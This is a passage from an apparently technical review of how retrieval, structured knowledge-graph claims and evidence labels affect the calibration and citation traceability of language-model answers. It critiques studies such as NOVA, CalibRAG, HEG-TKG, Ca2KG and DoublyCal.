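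Uncertainty may fall partly because a document gives the model something to copy. The other model, Llama 2, stayed about as uncertain or became slightly more so when an irrelevant document didn't change its answer. Most of the overall fall in its uncertainty must therefore have come from questions where the document did change its answer.

Soudani and colleagues set out five conditions that a sound measure of uncertainty should meet when a model receives a document:

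- If the answer stays the same and the document supports it, uncertainty falls.
- If the answer stays the same and the document contradicts it, uncertainty rises.
- If the answer changes from one that the document contradicts to one that it supports, uncertainty falls.
- If the answer changes from one that the document supports to one that it contradicts, uncertainty rises.
- If the document is irrelevant and the answer stays the same, uncertainty barely changes.

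None of the seven measures met all five. They generally fell when they should have, but they also fell in the two cases where they should have risen. The models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are old, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

Unhelpful text can also make answers worse. *Not One Belief* (2026) took questions that four models had answered correctly and added one retrieved sentence that lacked the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 30% and 78%, depending on the model. If confidence also rises, as it did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the gap between confidence and accuracy widens. Retrieval can widen this gap even when it improves accuracy. *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2024) found that giving Llama 3.1 8B a retrieved document made it more accurate but also more overconfident,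 so its ECE increased.

Sampling several answers doesn't solve the problem if every sample uses the same bad passage. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) describes a question about which pharaoh an Egyptian temple honours. The answer is Seti I, but the system retrieved material on Ramesses II, whose temple is next door, and answered "Ramesses II" five times out of five. With ordinary text retrieval, all five samples agreed for 59% of wrong answers, compared with 42% when the system retrieved from a knowledge graph. Retrieval may not have caused all of these errors, since a model can also be consistently wrong from memory. Either way, agreement among the samples doesn't reveal the error. In the temple example, comparing the answer with the retrieved passages did reveal it, because the passages contradicted the answer.

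Giving a model part of an answer might be worse than giving it none. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 160 questions that each required three linked facts, and supplied none, one, two or all three of the facts along with the retrieved passages. Lathkar then used AUC to measure how well a confident tone predicted a poor answer. An AUC of 0.5 means no relationship, and a higher value means that confident answers tended to be worse. The AUC was 0.613 with no facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three. Lathkar's explanation is that one confirmed fact commits the model to a line of reasoning, which it then completes from memory.

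The idea is plausible, but the rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is weak evidence for it. With 160 questions, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the rise could easily be chance. The rise also did not appear for questions that needed two or four facts. The measure is indirect too, because Lathkar judged confidence from the answer's wording and counted an answer as poor if retrieval from a graph would have produced a better one, whether or not the answer was wrong. The fall once the model had all three facts is larger and less surprising.

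### How much better can plain text do?

These failures all come from systems that pass text to a model and accept its confidence without checking it. Several methods do considerably better, still without structured claims.

The simplest is to check whether the retrieved text supports the answer. Soudani and colleagues take an existing uncertainty score $U$ and adjust it:

$$U' = (1.2 - 0.05\,E - 0.05\,S_{\text{old}} - 0.9\,S_{\text{new}})\,U$$

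Here $E$ is the similarity between the model's answers with and without the document, $S_{\text{old}}$ is how well the document supports the answer given without it, and $S_{\text{new}}$ is how well it supports the answer given with it. All three run from 0 to 1. The uncertainty shrinks to a fifth of its original value if the answer stays the same and the document fully supports it, and grows by a fifth if the answer changes and the document supports neither version. When a small fact-checking model supplied the support scores, the AUC of one common measure for Llama 2 rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on one set of questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on another and from 0.64 to 0.72 on the third.

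However, Soudani and colleagues assume that the document is trustworthy and does not contradict itself. If a conspiracy website clearly supported the model's answer, the formula would cut the uncertainty by up to 80%. The formula checks how the answer relates to the text but not the quality of the text, which a grade could indicate.

Liu and colleagues instead trained their models to allow for bad passages. Their method, NOVA, has three rules. If the passages contradict each other, the model should rely on what it already knows. It should do the same if no passage is helpful, and it should always ignore irrelevant ones. To make training examples, each model answered questions several times, and each time it first judged whether each passage could answer the question and whether the passages agreed. The researchers kept responses in which these judgements were correct and the model had followed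 the rules. Among those, they chose the response whose confidence best fitted the outcome. About 2,000 examples were enough. Averaged over the four models and four sets of questions, the results were:

| Method | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an answer and a confidence | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Putting the rules in the prompt | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.41 | 0.65 |
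| Training that includes judgements of the passages (NOVA) | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Training on the confidence numbers alone brought no improvement on average. The gain came from also training the models to sort the passages before answering, in effect labeling each piece of evidence themselves. This gain carried over to passages from a real search system, where ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30. That is still poor, and nobody has shown that the method helps larger models, which may need it less.

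The rule about contradictions also suits trivia better than science. For zinc, a model following it would set aside both the Cochrane review and Hemilä and Chalker's reanalysis and go by what it remembers, whereas a human expert would ask which analysis was more sound.

CalibRAG, a system by Jang and colleagues, trains a separate forecaster without changing the answering model. For each training question, the system retrieves 20 documents. A model writes guidance based on one document, and a simulated user (another copy of the model) reads the guidance and answers the question ten times. If seven of the ten answers are right, the forecaster learns to give that document a score of 0.7. For a new question, the forecaster scores 20 documents, and the system uses the one with the highest score and states that score as its confidence. If the highest score is below 0.5, the system can reword the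 search and try again.

The table compares CalibRAG with other ways of choosing or judging documents. The last column is the Brier score that each system would get by always stating its own average accuracy.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Brier score | Brier score if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Small ranking model | 35% | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 as ranker | 39% | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
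| HotpotQA | CalibRAG | 42% | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Natural Questions | Self-RAG | 36% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Natural Questions | CalibRAG | 37% | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| WebQA | Self-RAG | 40% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| WebQA | CalibRAG | 41% | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

An ECE of 0.11 on HotpotQA is far better than anything NOVA achieved there, although the two studies used different models and set-ups. The comparison somewhat favors CalibRAG, because a ranking score is meant to order documents, not to give a probability. But Jang and colleagues also report better calibration than several methods trained to produce confidence estimates. The advantage held on three sets of medical questions, even though the forecaster was trained only on general ones.

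The results are less impressive on the other two sets of questions in the table, where CalibRAG ran on the older Llama 2 and its Brier scores were slightly worse than those of a system that always stated its average accuracy. Because every "user" was a language model, the experiments also can't show how people would respond to the scores.

Given these results, graded claims need a stronger baseline than an untrained model reading raw passages. An experiment with only that baseline could show a large improvement in calibration that a few thousand training examples would have produced anyway. A method like CalibRAG would be a fairer comparison.

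Such a forecaster needs questions with known answers, and trivia provides plenty. It could not learn this way how much to trust a document about zinc, because the right answer is unknown. For open questions like that, an evidence grade is probably the best available training signal.

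## Does retrieving structured claims improve on retrieving text?

A graph of sourced claims could improve an assistant's calibration or its traceability, which is the ability to follow a statement in an answer back to the exact source that supports it. One can improve without the other. For example, an assistant could link a sentence about zinc to the right paper but still state a low-certainty finding as fact, or it could give a sensible probability without citing a source.

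### Tracing claims about rare diseases

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) tested traceability on 36 written cases. The cases covered three pairs of nerve and muscle diseases that doctors can easily confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. Models had to tell the two diseases apart, predict their course or justify a treatment.

The researchers first checked whether models could cite papers from memory. PubMed, a database of medical papers, gives each paper a number called a PMID, so a program can check whether a cited paper exists. Four models that weren't told to cite papers produced only two PMIDs in total, both for unrelated papers. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to cite a PMID for every claim, it produced 577 different ones. Only 88 of these (15%) were for papers in the right field, while 455 were for papers in other fields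 and 34 didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse, at 12% and 10%.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that such citations are worse than none, because a reader who looks one up will find a real paper and may not notice that it is about something else. The warning is fair, but the models had no search tool, so the test measured how well they remember arbitrary numbers. It shows that an assistant should look up its citations, but does not show whether it should look them up in text or in a graph.

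The researchers then built HEG-TKG, a graph covering the six diseases. Two models read PubMed abstracts and extracted triples, each with a supporting quotation and a PMID. The researchers added facts from curated references such as GeneReviews, a guide to genetic diseases. The graph has 6,316 links and draws on 987 papers. Many links include an age or a duration, such as the age at which boys with Duchenne lose the ability to walk.

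GPT-4.1 then answered every case in three ways: from memory, with ten short passages of text, and with an average of 181 links from the graph. The passages came from largely the same sources as the graph.

| | Memory only | Text passages | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected clinical points covered | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| Claims with a PMID beside them | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| AI judges' score for verifiability, out of 5 | 4.34 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
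| The same, after judges saw a check of the PMIDs | 1.38 | 1.43 | 4.65 |

The differences in coverage could easily be chance, so the graph added citations without clearly making the answers more or less complete.

The last two rows show scores from three small AI judges. In the first round, the judges gave all three versions similar scores, although two versions contained no PMIDs. In the second round, the judges also received a report on which PMIDs were real and relevant, and scores for those two versions fell sharply. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that AI judges can't assess citations without outside data, and the first round supports this. The second round is less informative, because its prompt included an instruction to give a low score to any answer without PMIDs.

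Three neurologists also rated answers for verifiability without being told which system had produced them. One senior neurologist gave the memory-only answers an average of 2.35 out of 5 and the graph answers 4.00. A trainee gave them 3.03 and 3.69, and a neuromuscular specialist, who rated only eleven answers, gave them 2.50 and 3.80. All three also gave the graph answers higher averages on the other four measures, which included safety and completeness, but only two of those twelve differences were statistically significant.

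The three neurologists who gave these ratings all co-authored the paper, and the PMIDs in the text would have made it easy to guess which answers came from the graph. They did not rate the answers based on text passages, so their scores only compare the graph with no retrieval.

### How much of an answer is traceable?

Ahmed and colleagues describe the graph answers as 100% verifiable, even though only 37% of the claims have a PMID beside them. They reason that a reader can trace the other claims through the stored list of every link the system gave the model.

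This is too generous, because some of the uncited claims probably didn't come from the graph. The prompt instructed the model to add its own clinical expertise and mark those additions with the word "Clinically". If the model omitted that word, a reader could check all 181 links and find no source for the claim.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted 15 false statements into the evidence. The model still gave the correct answer in 12 cases, which shows how much it relied on memory. It partly adopted one false statement and fully adopted two, including the dangerous claim that corticosteroids, a standard treatment for Duchenne, make the disease worse. Resisting false evidence is useful, but when the model draws on memory to do so, the evidence list is not a complete record of where the answer came from.

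A citation also has to support its claim. The researchers had GPT-4.1 compare the claim with the cited paper's abstract in 200 claim-paper pairs. The abstract directly supported the claim in 106 pairs (53%), neither supported nor contradicted it in 92 (46%), and contradicted it in two (1%). In one contradiction, the answer gave the share of patients with a certain antibody as about 6%, but the abstract reported 4.2%.

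The paper's headline figure is that 99% of the claims were not contradicted. This is a weak test, since an irrelevant paper rarely contradicts anything. In one sampled citation that passed, the claim was about recovery from Guillain-Barré syndrome, but the paper was about a different disease, which weakens the eye muscles. The 53% figure is probably too low, because the abstract of a long guideline often lists its topics without giving the findings. The true rate of support must lie between the two, and finding it would require reading the full papers.

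If 37% of claims have a citation and about half of the cited abstracts directly support their claims, a reader could confirm roughly a fifth of the claims from an abstract alone. This estimate is rough because the sample deliberately balanced different types of evidence. A reader could still check far more claims than in the other two versions, where no claim had a PMID to look up.

### Does traceability require a graph?

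Ahmed and colleagues conclude that retrieving structured claims improves on retrieving text. Although the text version drew on overlapping sources, it produced no verifiable citations, so they argue that access to documents is not enough.

The experiment can't support this conclusion, because the researchers left the PMIDs out of the text version when they cut the documents into 500-character passages. The graph prompt also required the model to preserve PMID tags, while the text prompt asked it only to name a source where possible, as in "per GeneReviews". A model that followed the text prompt perfectly would have scored zero on traceability, because the score gives no credit for source names. The researchers estimate elsewhere in the paper that readers could independently verify about half of these names.

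The comparison therefore changed the structure of the evidence, the presence of identifiers, and the instruction to cite them. It probably also changed the amount of evidence, since ten short passages hold less than 181 links with quotations. The identifiers and instructions are the simplest explanation for the result. PubMed abstracts come with PMIDs, so the researchers could have put the number at the top of each passage and asked the model to copy it.

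DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases that Ahmed and colleagues discuss, also suggests that identifiers can work without such a graph. It searches live sources, and doctors who checked a sample of its references judged 95% of them accurate. Its task differs from theirs, so the figures are not directly comparable. DeepRare sometimes invents web addresses and may find different evidence each time it runs. A stored collection with fixed identifiers would avoid both problems, but it could contain text passages instead of structured claims.

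A graph might still contribute something that passages can't. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this is timing, because a program found 577 claims with specific ages or durations in the graph answers and none in the memory-only answers. But the senior neurologist rated the graph answers 4.17 out of 5 for giving specific times and the memory-only answers 3.78, so the program may have missed times that the model wrote in ordinary words.

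### Gold, silver and bronze

Each link in HEG-TKG has a tier. Gold means the fact comes from a curated reference, or that a model extracted the same fact from a paper. Silver means two models extracted the same triple, or two papers support it. Bronze means only one model extracted the triple, from one paper. About 2% of the retrieved links were gold, 9% silver and 89% bronze.

Ahmed and colleagues assigned the tiers confidence values of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70 by rule. They did not measure how often links in each tier are correct, so the values can't be read as probabilities.

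They also translate the tiers into GRADE's terms, with gold as high certainty, silver as moderate and bronze as low. This could seriously mislead a doctor, because the tiers record agreement between sources or between models, not the quality of the research. If two models both extracted "zinc shortens the common cold" from the abstract of the 2024 Cochrane review, the triple would be silver, which translates to "moderate", although the reviewers rated that evidence low. A large, well-run trial that only one model had processed would be bronze, which translates to "low".

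The 200-claim check gives no sign that higher tiers are more accurate. Abstracts directly supported 67% of bronze claims, 36% of silver claims and none of the seven gold claims. This doesn't show that gold links are worse, because five of the seven cited the same guideline, whose abstract contains few findings. The other two cited the off-topic paper on eye muscles.

Agreement between sources is still worth recording, but it should have its own field and name. Two models that extract the same triple from a paper are less likely to have misread it, so a silver label may be a reasonable guide to extraction errors.

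### Checking an answer afterwards

A system can also use structured claims to check an answer after the model has written it. *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes a tool from the drug company Novo Nordisk that does this for biomedical answers. The tool breaks an answer into triples and looks for each one in the passages the assistant retrieved and in a large knowledge graph built from papers, patents and clinical trials. If it finds no matching triple, a language model judges whether the relevant text supports or contradicts the claim.

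Each triple then gets one of four labels: supported by both the passages and the graph, by the passages only, by the graph only, or by neither. A separate flag marks contradictions. "Graph only" is the most interesting label because it can identify a true claim with a missing citation. For example, the graph supported the claim that vitamin B12 deficiency raises blood levels of homocysteine, but the supplied abstract didn't. Among the test claims that their abstracts contradicted or didn't support, about 10% got this label.

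TripleCheck is a decent fact-checker, but two models that compared the text directly, without triples or a graph, did better. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts, TripleCheck had an F1 score of 0.70, while the other two scored 0.79 and 0.74. F1 combines the share of a system's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, and 1 is perfect. The test somewhat understates how well TripleCheck works, because it covers only whether the abstract supports a claim and doesn't count support found in the graph.

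Converting sentences to triples can also change their meaning. One claim in the paper is that one protein represses another in response to a signal. TripleCheck turned this into two triples, one in which the first protein inhibits the second and one in which the signal induces the first. Neither triple includes the fact that the repression is a response to the signal. The same step would probably drop the "may" from a claim about zinc, and the tool could then label a claim as supported when it is stronger than the one in the answer.

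González and colleagues hope that the labels will help people decide how far to trust an answer. One biomedical researcher has reviewed 30 examples and found the breakdown useful. The reviewer treated the graph as more objective than the retrieved text, which is a little worrying because software extracted the graph's contents from documents too. The team did not measure calibration.

Two later systems also split an answer into claims and check each one. *VerifAI* (2026) compares the claims only with the retrieved evidence, while *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) also uses signals from a knowledge graph.

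### Are models better calibrated with a graph?

Giving a model facts from a graph does not by itself make its confidence accurate. Ren and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 on MetaQA, a set of computer-generated questions about films, and WebQSP, a set of questions that real users asked. Some questions need one step through the graph, such as finding a film's director, while others need three, such as finding who wrote the films that share a director with *Tiresia*.

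On MetaQA, GPT-3.5 with plain graph retrieval had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.433 on one-step questions and 0.821 on three-step questions. It answered 55% of the one-step questions and 18% of the three-step questions correctly. With the same accuracy and 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been almost the same, at 0.446 and 0.823.

Ca2KG asks the model for an answer three times. The first prompt is ordinary. The second tells the model to assume that its answer was wrong because the retrieved facts were poor, and the third tells it to assume that it used the facts badly. The last two prompts are counterfactual, since the model must suppose a failure that may not have happened. An answer that stays the same across all three prompts is probably safer to rely on than one that changes.

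The model then gives each answer a probability under each of the three prompts. The instructions say to use the share of the three attempts that produced the answer, so two out of three should give 0.67. The final score multiplies the average probability by a penalty for variation:

$$\text{score}(a) = \bar{c}(a)\,\bigl(1 - (c_{\max}(a) - c_{\min}(a))\bigr)$$

Here $\bar{c}(a)$ is the average of the three probabilities for answer $a$, and $c_{\max}(a)$ and $c_{\min}(a)$ are the highest and lowest. For the *Tiresia* question, GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 first answered "Luca Fazzi" and then, under both challenges, gave the correct answer, "Bertrand Bonello". All three probabilities for Bonello were 0.67, so the penalty was zero and the score was 0.67. The method is a vote among three attempts when the model follows the instructions exactly, but it doesn't always follow them. On a question about the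 capital of Argentina, the model answered Buenos Aires in two of the three attempts but gave probabilities of 0.62, 0.68 and 0.80, and the score fell to 0.57.

These are the main results for GPT-3.5. The last column is the Brier score (lower is better) that each system would get if its confidence always equaled its average accuracy.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if constant |
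|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA, one step | Plain graph retrieval | 55% | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.247 |
| | Four guesses with probabilities | 81% | 0.160 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| | Ca2KG without the two challenges | 87% | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.117 |
| | Ca2KG | 88% | 0.067 | 0.078 | 0.109 |
| MetaQA, three steps | Plain graph retrieval | 18% | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.146 |
| | Four guesses with probabilities | 84% | 0.094 | 0.127 | 0.136 |
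| | Ca2KG without the two challenges | 82% | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.150 |
| | Ca2KG | 90% | 0.055 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| WebQSP, one step | Ca2KG | 77% | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.178 |
| WebQSP, three steps | Ca2KG | 82% | 0.108 | 0.128 | 0.148 |

Ca2KG reduced the ECE on MetaQA to 0.067 and 0.055, but the counterfactual prompts account for only part of the drop. Most of it came from the system getting many more answers right, which brought its accuracy closer to its confidence. Without the prompts, the ECE had already fallen to 0.134 and 0.172. The system's scores are still close to those of a model that always reports full certainty.

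Ren and colleagues don't explain why accuracy rose so much before the challenges had any effect. Their first prompt asks for a best guess on a single line, so the plain system may often have refused to answer or given answers in a form that the scoring rejected. Simply asking for four guesses with probabilities also brought large gains, which suggests that the plain system was an unusually weak baseline.

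The challenges helped on the film questions, where Ca2KG's Brier scores are clearly better than those from a constant confidence, so its confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong. On WebQSP, that was true only for GPT-3.5 on three-step questions. Ca2KG scored slightly worse than a constant with GPT-3.5 on one-step questions and with Llama 3 on both kinds.

The models are old, and newer ones may be less overconfident. The experiment also had no version that retrieved text, so it can't show whether a graph makes calibration better or worse. The method will often miss errors in the retrieved facts, as repeated sampling from the same passage does.

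*GRACE* (Yi, Minot and Lee, 2026) compared retrieval from text with retrieval from a graph, but measured how often a model tried to answer rather than its stated confidence. The model, GPT-4o mini, was asked questions about 100 research papers. With ordinary text retrieval, it attempted 45% of the questions and its accuracy was 20%. With GraphRAG, which builds a graph from a document and retrieves summaries of its parts, it attempted 90% and its accuracy was 28%. If accuracy counts refusals as wrong, GraphRAG added 8 percentage points of correct answers and 37 points of incorrect ones. A summary nearly always contains something on topic, which may encourage a model to answer when it should decline.

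Their system, GRACE, had a better balance, with 51% attempted and 28% right. It uses a graph to score how closely the claims in each passage connect to trusted documents, and gives the model the best passages as ordinary text. Structure may therefore be more useful for choosing evidence than for presenting it. But the three systems supplied different content, so these results can't separate the effect of how evidence is chosen from the effect of how it is presented.

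### The cost in coverage

Structured collections are usually selective, because somebody has to choose and process what goes into them. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost through this selection. They studied an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union, ahead of a referendum scheduled for August 2026 on whether to resume membership talks. An AI system answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once from the open web.

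Five experts reviewed the answers and flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they checked, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the curated articles far less often, and only for being out of date. But the articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and often didn't cover the question. The model then declined to answer, so it answered far fewer questions with the articles than with web search.

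Getting both benefits through prompting alone is hard. When the researchers put a list of trusted websites in the prompt, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. Fluent, relevant answers were also no more likely to have sound sources, so readers couldn't judge the sources by the quality of the writing.

Both collections in this study were text, so it shows the drawback of curation rather than of structure. Graphs are likely to have the same drawback, perhaps to a greater degree, since extraction also loses details. HEG-TKG, for example, covers six diseases. To compare it with other systems, Ahmed and colleagues searched four public collections containing 1,122 rare-disease cases and found none with any of the six. Even on Duchenne and Becker, which are within its scope, answers using the graph covered 66% of the expected points, compared with 77% for answers from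 memory alone. The researchers attribute this to treatment details that abstracts leave out.

An assistant could search the curated collection first and turn to the web if it finds nothing, as long as it tells the reader which one it used. It should probably also be less confident when it relies on the web.

### An experiment that would isolate structure

None of these experiments gave a model the same facts as text and as triples and then measured calibration. Doing so would require separating three things that usually come together: the format, the source identifier and the evidence grade. Each can be varied on its own, which makes eight versions. Here are four of them for zinc:

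| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Sentence | In eight trials, colds treated with zinc were 2.37 days shorter on average. |
| Sentence with source and grade | The same sentence, followed by: "Source: Cochrane 2024. Certainty of evidence: low." |
| Triples | (zinc, changes length of colds by, −2.37 days), (this result, comes from, 8 trials) |
| Triples with source and grade | The same triples, plus (this result, has source, Cochrane 2024) and (this result, has certainty, low) |

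The researchers should write the sentences from the triples. If they extracted triples from existing text, they would lose qualifications, and a difference between versions might reflect the missing words rather than the format. They should also keep the model, the amount of evidence and the instructions the same across versions. In particular, every version that includes a source should come with the same request to cite it, which was missing from the comparison by Ahmed and colleagues.

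To measure traceability, people would use the full papers to check what share of an answer's claims have a citation that supports them. If sentences with identifiers did as well as triples with identifiers, traceability would not require a graph. That result seems more likely, since copying an identifier from the top of a passage is easy.

Calibration is harder to test because the researchers need to know the right answers. They could use medical questions that large trials have since settled, and show the model only the earlier evidence. The model may already contain the trials' results, so a second set of questions about invented drugs would be a useful check. Both sets should include weak, conflicting and irrelevant evidence, because a model could do well by always being confident if all the evidence were good.

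The researchers should report AUC and the Brier score as well as ECE, because Ca2KG's results show that ECE can fall just because a model gets more answers right. They would also need a lot of questions. With 1,000 questions and 60% accuracy, the accuracy alone has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in ECE would mean little.

This design tests only how a model reads evidence. To test how a system finds it, researchers could let a text search and a graph search each choose the evidence, then present both selections as sentences. That comparison should also include CalibRAG, the text system with a trained confidence forecaster.

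## Does labelling each piece of evidence improve calibration?

Labelling each piece of evidence improved calibration in an experiment that changed only the labels. In *Double-Calibration*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 answer questions from chains of facts in a knowledge graph, with a number beside each chain showing how far to trust it. When they deleted the numbers and kept the facts, answer quality barely changed (F1 fell from 0.726 to 0.725), but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.031 to 0.212.

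This comparison is better controlled than most between graphs and text, because the model read the same facts in the same format both times. It is less clear why the numbers helped, or whether labels would help as much on harder questions.

### How DoublyCal scores evidence

Lu and colleagues' system, DoublyCal, uses a small model to find evidence in the graph and score it, and a larger model to answer questions using the scored evidence.

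The evidence consists of paths, which are instructions for moving through the graph. For the question "What is the name of Snoopy's brother?", one path starts at Snoopy and follows the "sibling of" link to two candidates, Spike and Belle. A more precise path also requires the candidate to be male, which leaves only Spike, the right answer.

A path's score is an estimate of the chance that a candidate it leads to is right:

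$$c = \frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of candidates and $s$ is the number that are right. This Beta-Bernoulli estimate treats each candidate as a coin toss with an unknown chance of success, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe what to expect before seeing any tosses. Lu and colleagues set both to 0.5, which is like starting with half a right answer and half a wrong one. The plain "sibling of" path has one right candidate out of two, so it scores (0.5 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.5. The path with the extra condition has one out of one, so it scores (0.5 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.75.

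Without the two halves, the second path would score a perfect 1 based on a single candidate. That matters because most paths lead to only a few candidates. When Lu and colleagues trained the system on the raw proportions instead, its ECE on WebQSP was 0.134, much worse than 0.031 but still better than with no labels.

The formula works only on questions with known answers. The small model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, therefore learns from scored examples to write a path and a score for a new question. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for useful paths and accurate scores, with 85% of the reward depending on the path. The small model writes three paths for each test question. A program looks them up in the graph and puts the resulting facts and scores into the prompt for the main model, which must list every possible answer and the probability that each is correct.

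### What the labels changed

The figures at the start of this section come from a version of DoublyCal without reinforcement learning. The full version gave similar results on WebQSP, and the researchers also tested it on MetaQA's film questions:

| Questions | F1: without labels, with labels | ECE: without labels, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 0.758, 0.767 | 0.206, 0.045 |
| MetaQA, one step | 0.953, 0.951 | 0.164, 0.067 |
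| MetaQA, two steps | 0.977, 0.979 | 0.437, 0.012 |
| MetaQA, three steps | 0.803, 0.854 | 0.572, 0.059 |

The labels reduced ECE every time, and they also improved the answers to three-step questions.

The results were weaker on CWQ, a harder set whose questions need up to four steps. DoublyCal's F1 there was about 0.50, and its ECE was about 0.18, meaning its confidence was off by about 18 percentage points on average. Two other graph systems, which gave the model no labels, had ECEs of 0.27 and 0.40 when asked for probabilities in the same way. Lu and colleagues did not test DoublyCal on CWQ with only the labels removed, so the labels may account for only part of its advantage. They also note that their paths work poorly for questions that involve comparing or counting things.

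### Why did the labels help?

According to Lu and colleagues, the labels restrain an overconfident model by giving it an outside estimate of how good its evidence is. The results on two-step film questions don't fit this explanation. Without labels, the model's F1 was 0.977, so nearly all its answers were right. An overconfident model with that accuracy could have an ECE of only a few hundredths, because confidence can't exceed 1. The model's ECE was 0.437, so it was seriously underconfident, with an average confidence of around 0.55.

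One likely reason is that many film questions have several right answers. The prompt asks for the probability that each answer is correct, so two right answers could both get 0.95. A model that misreads this as a request to divide 100% between them would give each about 0.5. In the two examples without labels that Lu and colleagues print, the model's probabilities do add up to exactly 1. If the model did misread the prompt, the labels may have helped partly by showing it that each answer could have its own high probability. A clearer prompt might achieve the same thing.

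Another of their examples also suggests that the labels don't work simply by identifying the best evidence. The question was where Martin Luther King Jr. grew up. The small model gave the same label, 0.8, to the path to Atlanta, where he was born, and the path to Memphis, where he died. Without the labels, the main model gave Atlanta 0.8 and Memphis 0.2. With them, it still gave Atlanta 0.8 but lowered Memphis to 0.1, even though the label on the Memphis path was far too high.

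The scores were also poor estimates when used alone. Lu and colleagues skipped the main model and took whatever a path led to as the answer and its score as the confidence. This gave an ECE of about 0.21 on WebQSP, no better than the main model without labels. The good calibration came from combining the scores with the main model, which did not just copy them.

To help explain the effect, researchers could put 0.8 on every path, or shuffle the scores among the paths. If calibration stayed good, the model would be benefiting from the presence of numbers rather than from what they mean. They should also report AUC, because Lu and colleagues' two measures, ECE and a close variant of it, don't show whether right answers got more confidence than wrong ones.

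### Labels that need an answer key

DoublyCal learns its scores from the benchmark's answers, so it can also learn the benchmark's mistakes. One WebQSP question asks where George W. Bush lived as a child, and the accepted answer is New Haven, his birthplace. A competing system answered "Midland" with full confidence. Lu and colleagues present this as an overconfident error, but Bush spent much of his childhood in Midland, Texas. DoublyCal gave the New Haven path a score of 0.8, and the main model answered "Connecticut" with a confidence of 0.3.

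Like CalibRAG's forecaster, DoublyCal can't learn to score claims whose truth is unknown, such as "zinc shortens colds". A GRADE rating is available for such claims, but the main model would have to turn a word like "low" into a number. DoublyCal gives the main model numbers on the same scale as the ones it has to write, which probably makes them easier to use.

The experiments that removed only the labels also all used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, on short factual questions. Lu and colleagues did test DoublyCal with GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and average ECE across these and GPT-3.5 fell from 0.294 to 0.076. However, the baseline models had no retrieved facts, so this drop shows the combined effect of the facts and the labels. Ca2KG reduced ECE on film questions by challenging the model's first answer, without labelling the evidence, so a newer model might need the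 labels less.

### Labelling whole sources

Scoring every path takes a trained model, and many systems instead rate whole documents or their sources. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, gave each retrieved document a label of high, medium or low credibility. They started with its relevance to the question, lowered the level if the document was old, and then took the lower of that level and the level of its source:

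$$\text{credibility} = \min\bigl(\max(R - \lfloor T/h \rfloor,\ 1),\ S\bigr)$$

$R$ is relevance and $S$ is source reliability, both from 1 (low) to 3 (high). $T$ is the document's age when the question was asked, and $h$ is the age at which it loses a level. A highly relevant article from a reliable newspaper would drop from high to medium once its age passed $h$. Taking the minimum means high relevance can't make up for an unreliable source. But a single label hides why a rating is low, and a reader would treat an old, reliable report differently from a recent fake.

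One of their tests was a news quiz in which at least half the articles were fakes written by language models. The labels in this test were unusually good, because the researchers knew which articles were fake and marked them as low. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Documents only | Documents reranked | Documents with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.231 | 0.427 | 0.408 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.430 | 0.306 | 0.279 |
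| Mistral 7B | 0.204 | 0.373 | 0.315 |
| Mistral 7B, trained to use labels | – | – | 0.613 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that untrained models are not very sensitive to credibility labels. The labels helped ChatGPT and Mistral but made Llama worse, so "unreliable" might be a better description. For all three models, reranking the documents worked slightly better than labelling them, and training made much more difference than either. These models are several generations old, and the scores measure how well they answered, not whether their confidence was accurate.

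Pan and colleagues' labels for the news quiz depended on knowing which sources were reliable. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, estimate credibility from agreement among the retrieved documents instead. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings are close together. The method assumes that there is an ideal "true" document, which nobody can see, and estimates each real document's distance from it by comparing three documents at a time:

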